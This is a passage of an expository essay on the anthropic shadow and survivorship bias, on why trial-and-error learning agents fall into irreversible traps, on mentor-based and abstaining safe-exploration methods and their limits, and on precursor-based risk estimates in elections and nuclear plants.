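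A critic could still object that a barking dog does not kill anyone, whereas a fatal eruption would have prevented Jack from existing. To test whether this matters, Thomas adds Jill, who lives on Mars at the same time as Jack. Mars has no risk of extinction, so Jill could have found a fatal eruption in Earth's past, but when she studies Earth's record, she finds the same thing Jack does.

Jack and Jill can share almost all their evidence. Both know how eruptions work, what has happened on Earth, and that they both exist. Each also knows "I am either Jack or Jill". The only relevant difference is that Jack knows he is Jack. For this to change his estimate of P, being Jack would have to be more probable under some values of P than under others. But given the shared evidence, he could be either person whatever P is, and the natural view is that each is equally likely. Jack should therefore agree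 with Jill. By the same reasoning, the robot should agree with an owner who has watched it from the start and knows everything it knows.

### What the earlier models left out

Thomas traces the supposed bias in all three earlier papers to the same omission. Each paper takes some form of survival as given and then analyzes only what the remaining evidence adds. Ćirković and colleagues in effect read the second row of the table without the first.

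Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it as given that humans survived long enough to become observers, although this is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. The full evidence is that the species has lasted 200,000 years and that observers appeared within that time. Its likelihood is

F × e^(−200,000μ)

where F is the probability that observers appear within 200,000 years if the species lasts that long. Since F does not depend on the extinction rate, it has no effect on the comparison between rates. The original bounds of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000 therefore hold in all four models, including the one with a fixed time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues were right to trust their bounds, but they did not need to show that the fixed-time model was implausible.

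Tegmark and Bostrom take the evolution of observers as given and use only the late formation of Earth as evidence. Thomas also includes the fact that this region of space has survived for 13.7 billion years. If the mean time to a catastrophe is τ billion years, the probability of surviving that long is e^(−13.7/τ), which falls below 5% when τ is less than about 4.5. Tegmark and Bostrom's method, designed to avoid the bias, gave a lower limit of only 2.5 billion years because it discarded good evidence of safety.

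One defence of leaving survival out of the evidence is that people can never observe their own non-existence, so they should treat their survival as certain from the start. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, answers this with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger and survives. If survival is no evidence, the player has no reason to prefer either gun for a second round. But players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000, because they are sure to use the dangerous gun once. Jonas Moss, who had defended the argument in the comments, withdrew it after this exchange.

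### The disputed premise

Thomas expects controversy over his premise that people who know who they are should match their probabilities to known chances. If Jill learned that P was 10%, for example, she should give each eruption a probability of 10% before she looks at the record. The premise is hardly disputable for an ordinary coin, but fatal eruptions change how many people ever live, and on some theories that number affects what one should believe.

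These theories concern *self-locating evidence*, which is information about who, where or when one is. Suppose Jacob has forgotten his identity and gives even odds to a world with 10 people and a world with 100. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, he should reason as if he were a random member of whichever world is real. His chance of being Jacob is 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one, so when he learns his name, the odds shift to 10 to 1 in favour of the small world. The *doomsday argument* is that, by the same reasoning, humanity will probably die out fairly soon, since people alive today would otherwise be unusually early in a very long human history.

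Under the added *self-indication assumption*, a person's existence is itself evidence for worlds with more people. Jacob would then start with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the large world, and learning his name would bring them back to even. The two shifts cancel, so his final probabilities match the known chances. With the self-sampling assumption alone, Jill would give fatal eruptions a higher probability than their known chance.

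Thomas requires people in ordinary situations to match their beliefs to the known chances, without relying on the self-indication assumption. For someone with no idea who they are, he would "let the chips fall where they may". Otherwise, he argues, nobody could reason about a coin toss without first working out how its result might affect the world's population. This is reasonable, but he assumes an answer to a question that philosophers still dispute.

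The choice between the two assumptions matters less to the anthropic shadow than one might expect. One reader worked through a small example in a comment on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post named after Thomas's paper. The annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10, and the world lasts at most two years, with one observer in each. Under both assumptions, the observer in the second year should give the higher risk a probability of 5/14, or about 36%. Ordinary updating gives the same answer, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 5/14.

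The two assumptions diverge if the world may last for a third year. The self-indication assumption still gives the second observer 36%, while the self-sampling assumption gives 40%. The difference comes from the doomsday argument, because a safer world would probably have had a later observer as well. But 40% is still less than the initial 50%, so surviving the first year is still evidence of safety. Thomas's comparison also still applies, because any such pessimism would affect Jill, the Martian, as much as Jack, the Earthling, and so cannot come from Jack's inability to observe a fatal eruption.

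Crisford found that a full shadow needs two further assumptions. The first is that there are so many inhabited planets that some observers survive however high the risk. The second is that each observer's *reference class*, the group of which they count as a random member, is very narrow. It may include only observers at the same point in their planet's history.

An example with a fleet of robots shows the effect of the second assumption. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether every ledge on an island is sound or every ledge has a hazard of 10% per step. If a million robots set out, after 20 steps all of them are still walking on sound ledges, or about 122,000 are on dangerous ones, so there are survivors in both cases. If a surviving robot takes its reference class to be all the robots that set out, its chance of being among the survivors was 100% on sound ledges and 12% on dangerous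 ones, so it should be 89% confident that the ledges are sound. If its reference class includes only robots still walking after 20 steps, it was certain to be among them in both cases, so its confidence stays at 50%.

An awkward consequence of the narrow class is that the robot and its owner can disagree despite having the same facts. Suppose the owner picked out that robot's serial number at the start and has followed it ever since, without news of the others. The owner is 89% confident that the ledges are sound, because this particular robot would probably have fallen from dangerous ones, but the robot stays at 50%. Crisford also notes that Bostrom, one of the shadow's main proponents, had rejected the doomsday argument because it depends too heavily on the choice of reference class.

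Some authors still defend the shadow. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100. Turchin adds that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, in which case an unexpectedly small human action could trigger it. This second claim depends on the shadow, so Thomas's objection applies to it too.

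More recent work gives the shadow little support. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) argues that reasoning about selection has no special connection to observers and applies to anything that may have passed through a filter. This fits Thomas's use of a coin and a dog. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes that people condition on all their evidence while allowing that it could have been different. It finds that the choice of reference class does not affect the substantive conclusions if the class is large enough, whereas the shadow requires a narrow one.

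### Misled survivors with calibrated beliefs

Even if Thomas is right, survivors in dangerous places underestimate the danger. Suppose 2,000 robots each start on their own ledge. Half the ledges are sound, with a hazard of 0, and half are risky, with a hazard of 10% per step. The robots know these proportions but cannot tell which kind of ledge they are on.

| | Sound ledges | Risky ledges |
|---|---|---|
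| Robots at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Robots still walking after 20 steps | 1,000 | 122 |
| Each survivor's confidence that its ledge is sound | 89% | 89% |

A robot on a risky ledge has a 0.9^20, or about 12%, chance of surviving 20 steps. By Bayes' rule, each survivor should therefore be 1 / (1 + 0.12), or 89%, confident that its ledge is sound. The 122 survivors on risky ledges put the hazard of the next step at about 1.1% on average, when it is 10%, and none of them has evidence that would reveal the mistake.

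Yet as a group, the survivors have *calibrated* beliefs, meaning that statements they give a probability of 89% are true 89% of the time. Of the 1,122 robots still walking, 1,000 (89%) are on sound ledges. All the survivors have identical records, so no rule based on that evidence could correct the 122 on unsound ledges without making the other 1,000 too pessimistic.

Both sides of the dispute can therefore be partly right. Ćirković and colleagues consider a world with a given level of danger, where survivors' records make the world look safer than it is, on average. Thomas asks what a survivor should believe when it doesn't know which kind of world it is in. AIXI's growing belief that it is safe can also be judged in either way, against the actual danger in a given world or against what an agent should believe without knowing which world it is in.

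Calibration depends on the prior, however. If only 200 of the 2,000 ledges were sound, about 219 of the 1,800 robots on risky ledges would survive, along with all 200 on sound ones. Robots that still assumed an even split would be 89% confident of being safe, but only 48% of them would be. The error comes from the wrong starting proportions. Robots that knew the true proportions would arrive at 48% themselves. (Whether a calibrated belief helps a robot decide what to do next is a separate question.)

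### When survivorship bias is real

Thomas's argument does not justify choosing cases for study because they survived. In his example, David seeks out ten people aged 100 on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is little or no evidence that the diet is healthy, because David would probably have found ten such people even if it were not.

Suppose that 2% of people on the diet reach 100 if it is healthy and 0.5% if it is not. Among 10,000 people on the diet, David can then expect to find about 200 centenarians if it is healthy and 50 if it is not, so he is almost certain to find ten either way. If he had instead chosen ten people at random in their youth and all ten had reached 100, that result would be about a million times (4^10) as likely if the diet were healthy as if it were not. The ten centenarians could have identical medical histories in both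 studies, but the evidence differs because David chose them after they had reached 100 in the first study and before in the second.

A robot judging its own ledge is like the people David chose in their youth, because it was on the ledge from the first step. The owner who has lost the records of every destroyed robot is like David when he sought out centenarians. So is anyone who surveys only the 1,122 robots still walking to learn about ledges in general. In that survey, 89% of the ledges would be sound, although only half of all the ledges are.

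The same distinction applies to planets. One reader of Rose's post asked how Thomas could explain why people find themselves on a habitable planet when almost all planets are unfit for life. Another replied that Earth's long record is increasingly good evidence that Earth is hospitable, but poor evidence that other planets are. Ćirković first calculated the factor of 5.5 in a paper about life elsewhere in the galaxy, which concluded, among other things, that Earth's past cannot show how often catastrophes strike habitable planets in general. That conclusion does not depend on correcting the estimate for Earth. If the danger varies from planet to planet, observers will mostly find themselves on the safer ones, and judging by their own histories will lead them to underestimate the danger on the others.

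## Why trial and error fails when one error ends the trial

A survivor's beliefs about a danger can be well calibrated and still not help them decide whether to continue. A game with a revolver and an antique vase, in which nobody dies, illustrates the difference between having calibrated beliefs and having beliefs that help with that decision.

The revolver has six chambers. Either one or five of them are loaded, with equal probability, and the player doesn't know which. On each turn the player can spin the drum and fire at the vase, or quit and take the vase home. If the chamber is empty, the player receives and keeps a reward R. A bullet destroys the vase, which is worth V, and ends the game.

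### What a player learns from empty shots

With n bullets, a player who never quits can expect to win R × (6 − n)/n in total, which is 5R with one bullet and 0.2R with five. Before the first shot, the two cases are equally likely, so playing on is worth their average, 2.6R. An empty shot is five times as likely with one bullet as with five, so after one empty shot the odds are 5 to 1 in favor of one bullet. Playing on is then worth 5/6 × 5R + 1/6 × 0.2R = 4.2R.

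| Empty shots so far | Probability that there is only one bullet | Value of playing on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.6R |
| 1 | 83% | 4.2R |
| 2 | 96% | 4.8R |
| 3 | 99.2% | 4.96R |

Suppose the vase is worth 3R. A player with a free choice quits at once, because 3R is more than 2.6R. But if the rules force the player to fire once and the chamber is empty, the player should go on, because playing on is now worth 4.2R.

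The empty shot is evidence, since a forced player who ignored it would take the vase and give up 1.2R on average. Some people deny this, as some do with the anthropic shadow, because nobody still in the game could have seen anything else.

But the people who say this are right that survival can never be a reason to stop in this game, even though it changes the player's belief. Suppose the vase is worth only 2R, so that a free player starts firing. If there are five bullets, this is a mistake, because playing on is worth 0.2R and quitting is worth 2R. Yet every empty shot makes playing on look better, and the only shot that would be evidence for five bullets is the one that ends the game. About one in 216 players with five bullets survives three shots, and that player is then 99.2% sure of having the safer revolver.

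A free player could therefore ignore survival here without losing anything, because a player who should fire the first shot should keep playing forever, and any other player should never start. This depends on the danger staying constant. Suppose instead that the revolver starts with one bullet, and that after each empty shot someone tosses a coin out of the player's sight. The first time it lands heads, they permanently load four more chambers. The vase is worth 0.6R.

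Before the third shot, a player who ignores survival counts two tosses and estimates a 75% chance of five bullets. Playing on then seems worth only 0.54R, so the player quits. A player who updates on survival reasons that the second shot would probably have hit the vase if the first toss had been heads. That lowers the estimated chance of five bullets to 58% and makes playing on worth 0.77R. This player's estimate never rises above 62.5%, at which playing on is still worth 0.71R, so the player never quits. Over the whole game, the player who updates averages 1.57R, compared with 1.5R for the player who ignores survival.

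Surviving a round of Russian roulette can be a reason to stop playing. If a six-chamber revolver holds one bullet and the player does not spin the cylinder between shots, each empty chamber makes the next more likely to be loaded, and after five the sixth is certain to be. But the player can infer this only by knowing that there is one bullet and how the cylinder works.

With the vase at 3R and the original rules, a player who could look into the drum first would play with one bullet and quit with five. That is worth (5R + 3R)/2 = 4R on average, so the information is worth R more than quitting blind, and the player can't get it by playing. A player with the same revolver and a cupboard full of vases would not need to look, because they could learn how many bullets there were by breaking a few vases. Most reinforcement learning agents can learn this way because their environments are reset.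 Shaik and Venkataraman state formally that a reset every T steps confines the risk of an irreversible state to a window of T steps.

### Agents that have to try everything

The player can refuse to fire, but Cohen and colleagues proved that a large class of learning agents cannot keep refusing such risks, because of the requirements their designers set.

These agents are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, their expected future reward approaches the best still possible from their current situation. This standard is weak in one way, because an agent already in a trap meets it. Researchers already knew that agents built for low regret, a stricter standard, fall into traps. Cohen and colleagues showed that agents meeting even the weaker standard are bound to fall into them too.

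Their theorem applies to any event. If the environment satisfies a condition described below, then with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes "inaccessible", meaning that from some time on, the agent never again meets a recognisable situation in which a set course of action would have at least some fixed chance of causing the event. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated".

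"Incapacitated" here describes an agent in the real world that has no means of destroying itself, because such an agent has lost most of its other abilities too. Staff at mental hospitals know that even a pen gives a person such a means. The term doesn't apply to a chess program that can't destroy itself.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The condition, called the *No Heaven* assumption, is that no sequence of actions in the true environment leads to rewards that stay close to 1 forever. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't do so nearly all the time.

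A robot that passes a red button every day can illustrate the proof. It has pressed the button nine times and gained nothing. A computer program could generate a second environment that is identical to the real one until the tenth press, after which every reward is 1. Everything the robot has seen so far fits both environments equally well.

If the robot never presses the button again, it behaves the same way and receives the same rewards in both environments, and under No Heaven those rewards stay below 1. In the second environment, it passes up a reward of 1 per step every day, forever. An agent that approaches the optimum in every computable environment cannot do that, so it must press a tenth time. The same argument applies to the eleventh press and every later one. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma, and it holds for any computable course of action, of any length,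 in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

If each press has at least a 1% chance of causing an explosion, the robot has at most a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 presses and no chance of surviving infinitely many. It escapes only if it stops encountering the button. The No Heaven assumption matters because a robot that already received a reward of nearly 1 per step would lose nothing by leaving the button alone.

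For agents that approach the optimum only on average over time, either the event happens or the situations that give access to it become rare.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing a great deal. He was right not to jump, even though this meant he was not asymptotically optimal by the theorem's standard.

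The theorem covers an infinite lifetime and sets no deadline, so an agent could run for a century before pressing the wrong button. It also depends on the agent treating every computable environment as possible, including those in which pressing a button fails nine times and brings a great reward on the tenth. A designer who is willing to miss such rewards can build a more careful agent. Cohen and colleagues reach roughly this conclusion, that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal in a dangerous environment. Their result applies to three published agent designs, all of which try everything whether or not such a reward exists.

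AIXI, the theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments, is not among them, because it may stop exploring. In a simplified example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50% belief that the date will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the first step raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that the date will never come rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent takes the first action forever. There is about a 1% chance that it is wrong and gives up half its possible reward. Cohen and colleagues call this behaviour reasonable.

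### Leaving exploration to a mentor

One solution is for the agent to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent named Mentee that instead leaves exploration to a *mentor*. A mentor is a person or system that an agent can ask what to do instead of trying an action itself. Mentee's mentor takes over and acts, and need not be an expert.

Mentee starts with prior beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy. At each step it estimates how much its beliefs would change if it watched the mentor act for one step, two steps and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs, and never tries an action just to see what happens.

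Two results follow, provided that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among Mentee's hypotheses and that it discounts the far future. First, the probability that Mentee hands control to the mentor tends to zero. Its prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, so it cannot keep expecting to learn a fixed amount forever. Second, Mentee's long-run expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's, and may be higher, which a pure imitator's could not be. By then Mentee accurately predicts the results of copying the mentor, so it would notice if its own plan were doing worse.

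An experiment tested an approximation of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Each square held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor and than all three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

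The comparison is a little unfair to the other agents, because only Mentee had access to a mentor that knew where the traps were. But the experiment is meant to show the effect of that access. Mentee needed the mentor only to avoid traps, which the mentor did perfectly despite being poor at finding reward.

Cohen and colleagues show that Mentee explores as safely as its mentor acts, but they do not claim to guarantee that the agent as a whole is safe. It may generalise badly and enter a trap on a step when it takes the action it estimates to be best instead of exploring.

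### How often an agent has to ask

Mentee needs a prior over all computable environments, which no real machine can handle. Plaut and colleagues wanted a guarantee without such a prior. In their model, the agent sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for each step is 1 minus the probability of catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving every step. The agent never sees a payoff, so everything it learns comes from the mentor.

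They measure failure as the mentor's chance of surviving all T steps minus the agent's. They want this difference to approach zero as T grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks for help also approaches zero. Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average shortfall per step approach zero, which is far too lenient here. An agent with an extra hazard of 0.001 per step has a tiny average shortfall, but over 10,000 steps its chance of survival falls to about 1/22,000 of the mentor's.

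The first result is that, in the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The worst case is a path divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. Which one is safe is unrelated to the neighbouring sections, so an agent that has never asked in a section can only guess there.

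Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and a wrong action has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of killing the agent. The agent takes a million steps at random places along the path and asks 1,000 times, so it knows the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. It then guesses wrongly on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess adds too little risk to show up in any record the agent could keep, but together they reduce its chance of survival to about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

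With 10,000 questions, the agent could have asked once in every section. But the worst case for an agent with that many questions has more sections, and if the run is long enough, some number of sections will always make it fail.

The positive result rules out paths like this with two assumptions. The mentor's policy has to belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. One measure of learnability is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. A mentor who walks wherever the path is wider than some fixed width belongs to a class of dimension 1, because no such mentor would walk on the narrower of two paths and refuse the wider. In the construction above, the dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit. A finite VC dimension is enough if situations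 arise with some randomness, but the class has to meet a stricter condition if an adversary chooses them.

The other assumption is *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|payoff of the mentor's action here − payoff here of the mentor's action there| ≤ L × (distance between here and there)

L is a fixed number that the agent does not need to know. Suppose it is 0.001 per centimetre of path width, and the mentor has walked a stretch of path 60 cm wide. If the robot walks a stretch 55 cm wide, its risk is at most half a percentage point higher than the mentor's was.

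Their algorithm has two parts, and each covers for the other:

- The robot gives a weight to every candidate policy, for example one for each minimum width. At random moments it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagreed. It chooses a policy according to these weights. This limits how many mistakes it makes.
- Before acting, it looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor took the same action. If even that one is too different, it asks. This limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

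Under these assumptions, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help tend to zero. Plaut and colleagues conclude that a policy class that is learnable in settings without catastrophes is still learnable when catastrophes can occur, as long as the agent can ask for help. The algorithm does not require the agent to have seen a catastrophe or to know how likely one is.

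### From avoiding catastrophe to doing something useful

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing. In their 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues extended the guarantee to agents that must also collect reward, in environments that are never reset and where some states have no way back. They compare the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, every step the agent spends in Hell counts against it.

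The algorithm is a more general version of the one above, and its limit on lost reward follows mostly from avoiding catastrophe. The proof splits the agent's lost reward into the part lost by being in worse states than the mentor would have reached and the part lost by choosing worse actions in the states it is in. The algorithm does not use payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues could therefore choose one in which "catastrophe" means a step that takes the agent away from where the mentor would have gone. An agent that avoids this catastrophe stays among the mentor's states, and its total lost reward is at most T + 1 times its extra risk. As the extra risk shrinks towards zero, so does the lost reward per step.

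The result is the first of its kind for environments with infinitely many states. The difficulty is how slowly the numbers improve. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the share of steps with a question falls like T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, this gives:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of questions in a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
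|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 3 | 18% | 10^16 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

Describing a walking robot's joints alone takes far more than ten numbers. The bound on the extra risk contains the same factor, multiplied by the logarithm of T, so even with ten numbers, unless the constants are very small, it guarantees nothing over any run a robot could complete. These are worst-case bounds, and a real robot in an orderly world might need to ask much less. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not ready for practical use and suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded examples, so that it doesn't have to cover every region by asking.

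### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) removes the mentor and lets the agent do nothing. At each step, the agent can *abstain*, for a reward of 0, or *commit* to a policy it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1, but there is no limit on how much the agent can lose. An agent that abstains doesn't find out what would have happened if it had committed.

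In place of the mentor's knowledge, the agent uses two facts. Committing yields a positive reward on average in one familiar situation, and the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from that situation. The possible loss is therefore larger in unfamiliar situations, but still limited.

Proofs show that caution is necessary and that it has limits. Caution is necessary because, if very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite, an agent that always commits on the first step can have an infinite expected loss from that step alone. Standard algorithms commit this way when they try every action once.

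For the second, suppose a run has 1,000 steps, all at a distance of 1,000, with L = 1. Committing may gain 1 point every time, or it may lose 999. An agent that never commits may miss 1,000 points, and one that commits once to find out may lose 999. No algorithm can avoid risking about as much as the whole run could earn, because there is no safer step on which to try committing.

Between these extremes, their algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situation at a distance of ln T, which is about 14 for a million steps. The agent always abstains outside this boundary. Inside it, the agent divides the space into small cubes and tracks the average reward in each. It keeps committing in a cube until even an optimistic estimate of the reward there is below zero, then abstains in that cube permanently. With L = 1, the worst expected loss from any one commitment is about 14 points, which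 is large for a single step but tolerable over a million. If situations arise independently from a fixed distribution, the average loss per step compared with the best policy tends to zero.

This agent does learn by trial and error. It records its mistakes and stops making them, which is possible because the boundary excludes any mistake too large to make up for. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model contains no unconditionally irreparable error. A long enough run can make up for any loss in the model, however large, but not for a fall that destroys the robot. To protect the robot from a cliff, the boundary would have to exclude every position from which it could fall, and the agent would need to know those positions in advance.

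The assumption that doing nothing is safe also needs checking case by case. It holds in the revolver game because the designer wrote a safe option into the rules. A robot on a wide ledge can stand still, while an aircraft in flight has to keep moving. In Chen's declining environments, even the safe action leads to the catastrophe, only more gradually.

### What asking for help takes for granted

The guarantees for an agent with a mentor are relative to that mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal error at each step, it has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 steps, and so does an agent that matches it perfectly. Plaut and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that it may be better not to build an application if no nearly safe mentor exists for it.

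A mentor who is safe but not very good is less of a problem. According to Plaut and colleagues, an agent that Kosoy described in 2019 can learn to act optimally if its mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But that result also requires a finite number of states.

A safety aid can make a learning agent fail more often than it would alone. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes simulated walking robots with a recovery controller, a fixed program that takes over when the robot is about to fall. With a bad enough controller, a two-legged robot fell about three times as often as one that learned without help, and it failed to learn its task. The method's main defence is to have the robot imitate a recovery only if it worked. Under a softer version of this rule, the robot also learned from failed recoveries, and it fell more often and got lower reward. Filtering out failed recoveries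 is easy in simulation, because the robot gets up again and each failure is recorded. If a fall would destroy the robot, it would discover that its controller was bad only at the first failed rescue, too late to use that information.

What the agent asks its supervisor also matters. If the supervisor could recognise danger as it arose, the agent could act freely and the supervisor could veto only the dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues agree that this would be better than Mentee, because it interferes less. But they worry that in a complicated environment, people avoid many dangerous courses of action simply because these are too strange and elaborate to occur to them. If asked to approve such a plan, they might see nothing wrong with it. For example, a mountain guide who has always kept to the path may not know that a certain overhang of snow would give way. A robot that copies the guide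 stays off the overhang, but if it asks for permission to cross, the guide might grant it.

Local generalization is the harder assumption to defend near a cliff. A robot 51 cm from the edge can safely take a 50 cm stride towards it, but at 49 cm the same stride is fatal. The payoff falls from 1 to 0 over 2 cm, so L would have to be at least 0.5 per centimetre. Between 50.1 cm and 49.9 cm, L would have to be at least 5, and the required value grows without limit as the two positions approach 50 cm from either side. If the robot measures similarity by position, the assumption is therefore false around the point where a safe stride becomes fatal.

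Plaut and colleagues discuss a medical version of this. Two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they argue, a good description of the images would treat the two as dissimilar, and the agent wouldn't need that description itself as long as it could tell when a situation was unfamiliar. This is true, but to detect unfamiliarity at the right point, the agent must already know where the danger begins, and it can't have learned that from its own fatal errors. They list the need for a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations among the method's limitations, and note that building one is a major open problem.

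Finally, the mentor has to answer in time. In both models with a mentor, the answer arrives before anything else happens. But a car at 60 miles per hour travels about 80 metres while a remote supervisor takes three seconds to reply. Late help can be nearly useless, as it was for the simulated moon lander that learned only to avoid emergency stops.

Deploying more systems adds to the delay. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have its own human supervisor. If 1,000 robots each took one step per second and asked as often as Mentee did in the grid, their supervisors would get 67 questions a second.

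An agent with a slow mentor has to ask for help early, while it can still wait safely. Waiting carries its own risk, so even an agent with a mentor needs a safe way to abstain from acting. For example, a robot that is already slipping has no safe way to abstain, and a slow mentor can't answer in time to help it.

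## Near misses and early stages of accidents as evidence

A robot that has never fallen may still have slipped many times, and its record can contain every slip. A slip is a *near miss*, an event that could have led to the catastrophe but did not. If every fall begins with a slip, the frequency of falls is a product:

frequency of falls = frequency of slips × probability that a slip becomes a fall

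Engineers call the early event a *precursor*. They can count precursors even if the accident itself has never happened. Suppose a country's nuclear plants record 50 precursors in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and each precursor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going on to damage the reactor's core. The frequency of core damage is then

50/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.00005

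or 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year. If precursors differ in seriousness, the analyst adds up their separate probabilities and divides the sum by the reactor-years. Without the precursors, 1,000 reactor-years free of core damage would only support an upper bound of 3 in 1,000, which is 60 times as high.

The second factor is the weak point. Fifty events are enough to estimate the first factor to within about 30%, but the record contains no core damage, so the figure of 1 in 1,000 has to come from another source. If the true figure is 1 in 100, the answer is wrong by a factor of ten. The formula also leaves out any accident that happens without the precursor, such as a falling rock hitting a robot that has a good grip.

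### An election decided by one vote

In one well-studied case, the second factor can be calculated almost entirely by arithmetic. No single vote has ever decided an American presidential election. Gelman (2005), in *Estimating the probability of events that have never occurred*, points out that 50-odd elections are too few to estimate the chance by counting, and that earlier researchers had often calculated it from theory alone. One of their models, the binomial distribution, treats votes as independent tosses of a coin with a known bias. With a million voters, it gives a tie a probability of about 1 in 1,250 if each voter has a 50% chance of choosing the first candidate, but about 1 in 10^90 if the chance is 51%, and nobody knows that chance so precisely before an election.

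*Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) uses forecasting models based on real election data to estimate the chance of an exact tie. Close elections are the precursors to a tie, and there are many of them. Suppose a forecast gives a 4% chance that two candidates will finish within 10,000 votes of each other. With an even number of voters, that range contains 10,001 possible margins, and the forecast gives each of them nearly the same probability. An exact tie therefore has a chance of about 1 in 250,000.

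In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the chance that a single vote would decide a presidential election. They multiplied the chance that the voter's state would be necessary for victory by the chance that the state would be tied if it were necessary. A week before the 2008 election, they put the chance of casting the decisive vote at 1 in 60 million for the average voter and about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote mattered most. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord showed that the details of the forecast matter little in a simpler, single-level election. His proof assumes only that the distribution of vote shares has a single peak. Unless the result is a foregone conclusion, the chance of a decisive vote can't be much lower than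 1 divided by the number of voters.

This works so well because nobody tries harder to prevent a tie as the margin shrinks. But in a power plant, operators and safety systems respond as an accident develops, so the second factor depends on how well they perform.

### Precursors at nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has applied the decomposition for more than 40 years in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. In 1978 an expert committee asked for more use of operating experience, and an inquiry repeated the request after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which badly damaged a reactor core in Pennsylvania. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. Plants must report certain faults and shutdowns. A national laboratory screens the 100 to 200 reports that now need a full review each year and discards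 about 85% of them. The rest describe events such as a loss of outside power, a failed safety system, or an emergency shutdown with complications. For each of these, an analyst adjusts a risk model of that plant to match what happened.

The model uses *event trees*, which follow an accident from its first event through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose a plant loses its outside power. It has two diesel generators, each with a 5% chance of failing, and if both fail, the operators have a 90% chance of restoring power before the core overheats. If the failures are independent, the probability of core damage is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00025. If one generator was already out for maintenance, the analyst sets its chance of failing to 1, and the result rises to 0.005. The analyst does the same for any equipment that failed, but leaves equipment that worked at its usual chance of failing,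 because it might have failed on another day. The result is therefore 0.005 even if the second generator started. St Lucie, a plant in Florida, had an event of this kind in 1978, while refuelling, and the NRC's figure for it is also 0.005.

Often no accident has begun, and a test has only revealed a broken part. A generator that fails its monthly test may have been broken since the previous test. The analyst calculates how much the broken part raised the probability of core damage over that period, including any days when a second safeguard was also not working. An increase of at least 1 in a million makes the event a precursor, and an increase of at least 1 in 1,000 makes it a "significant" precursor.

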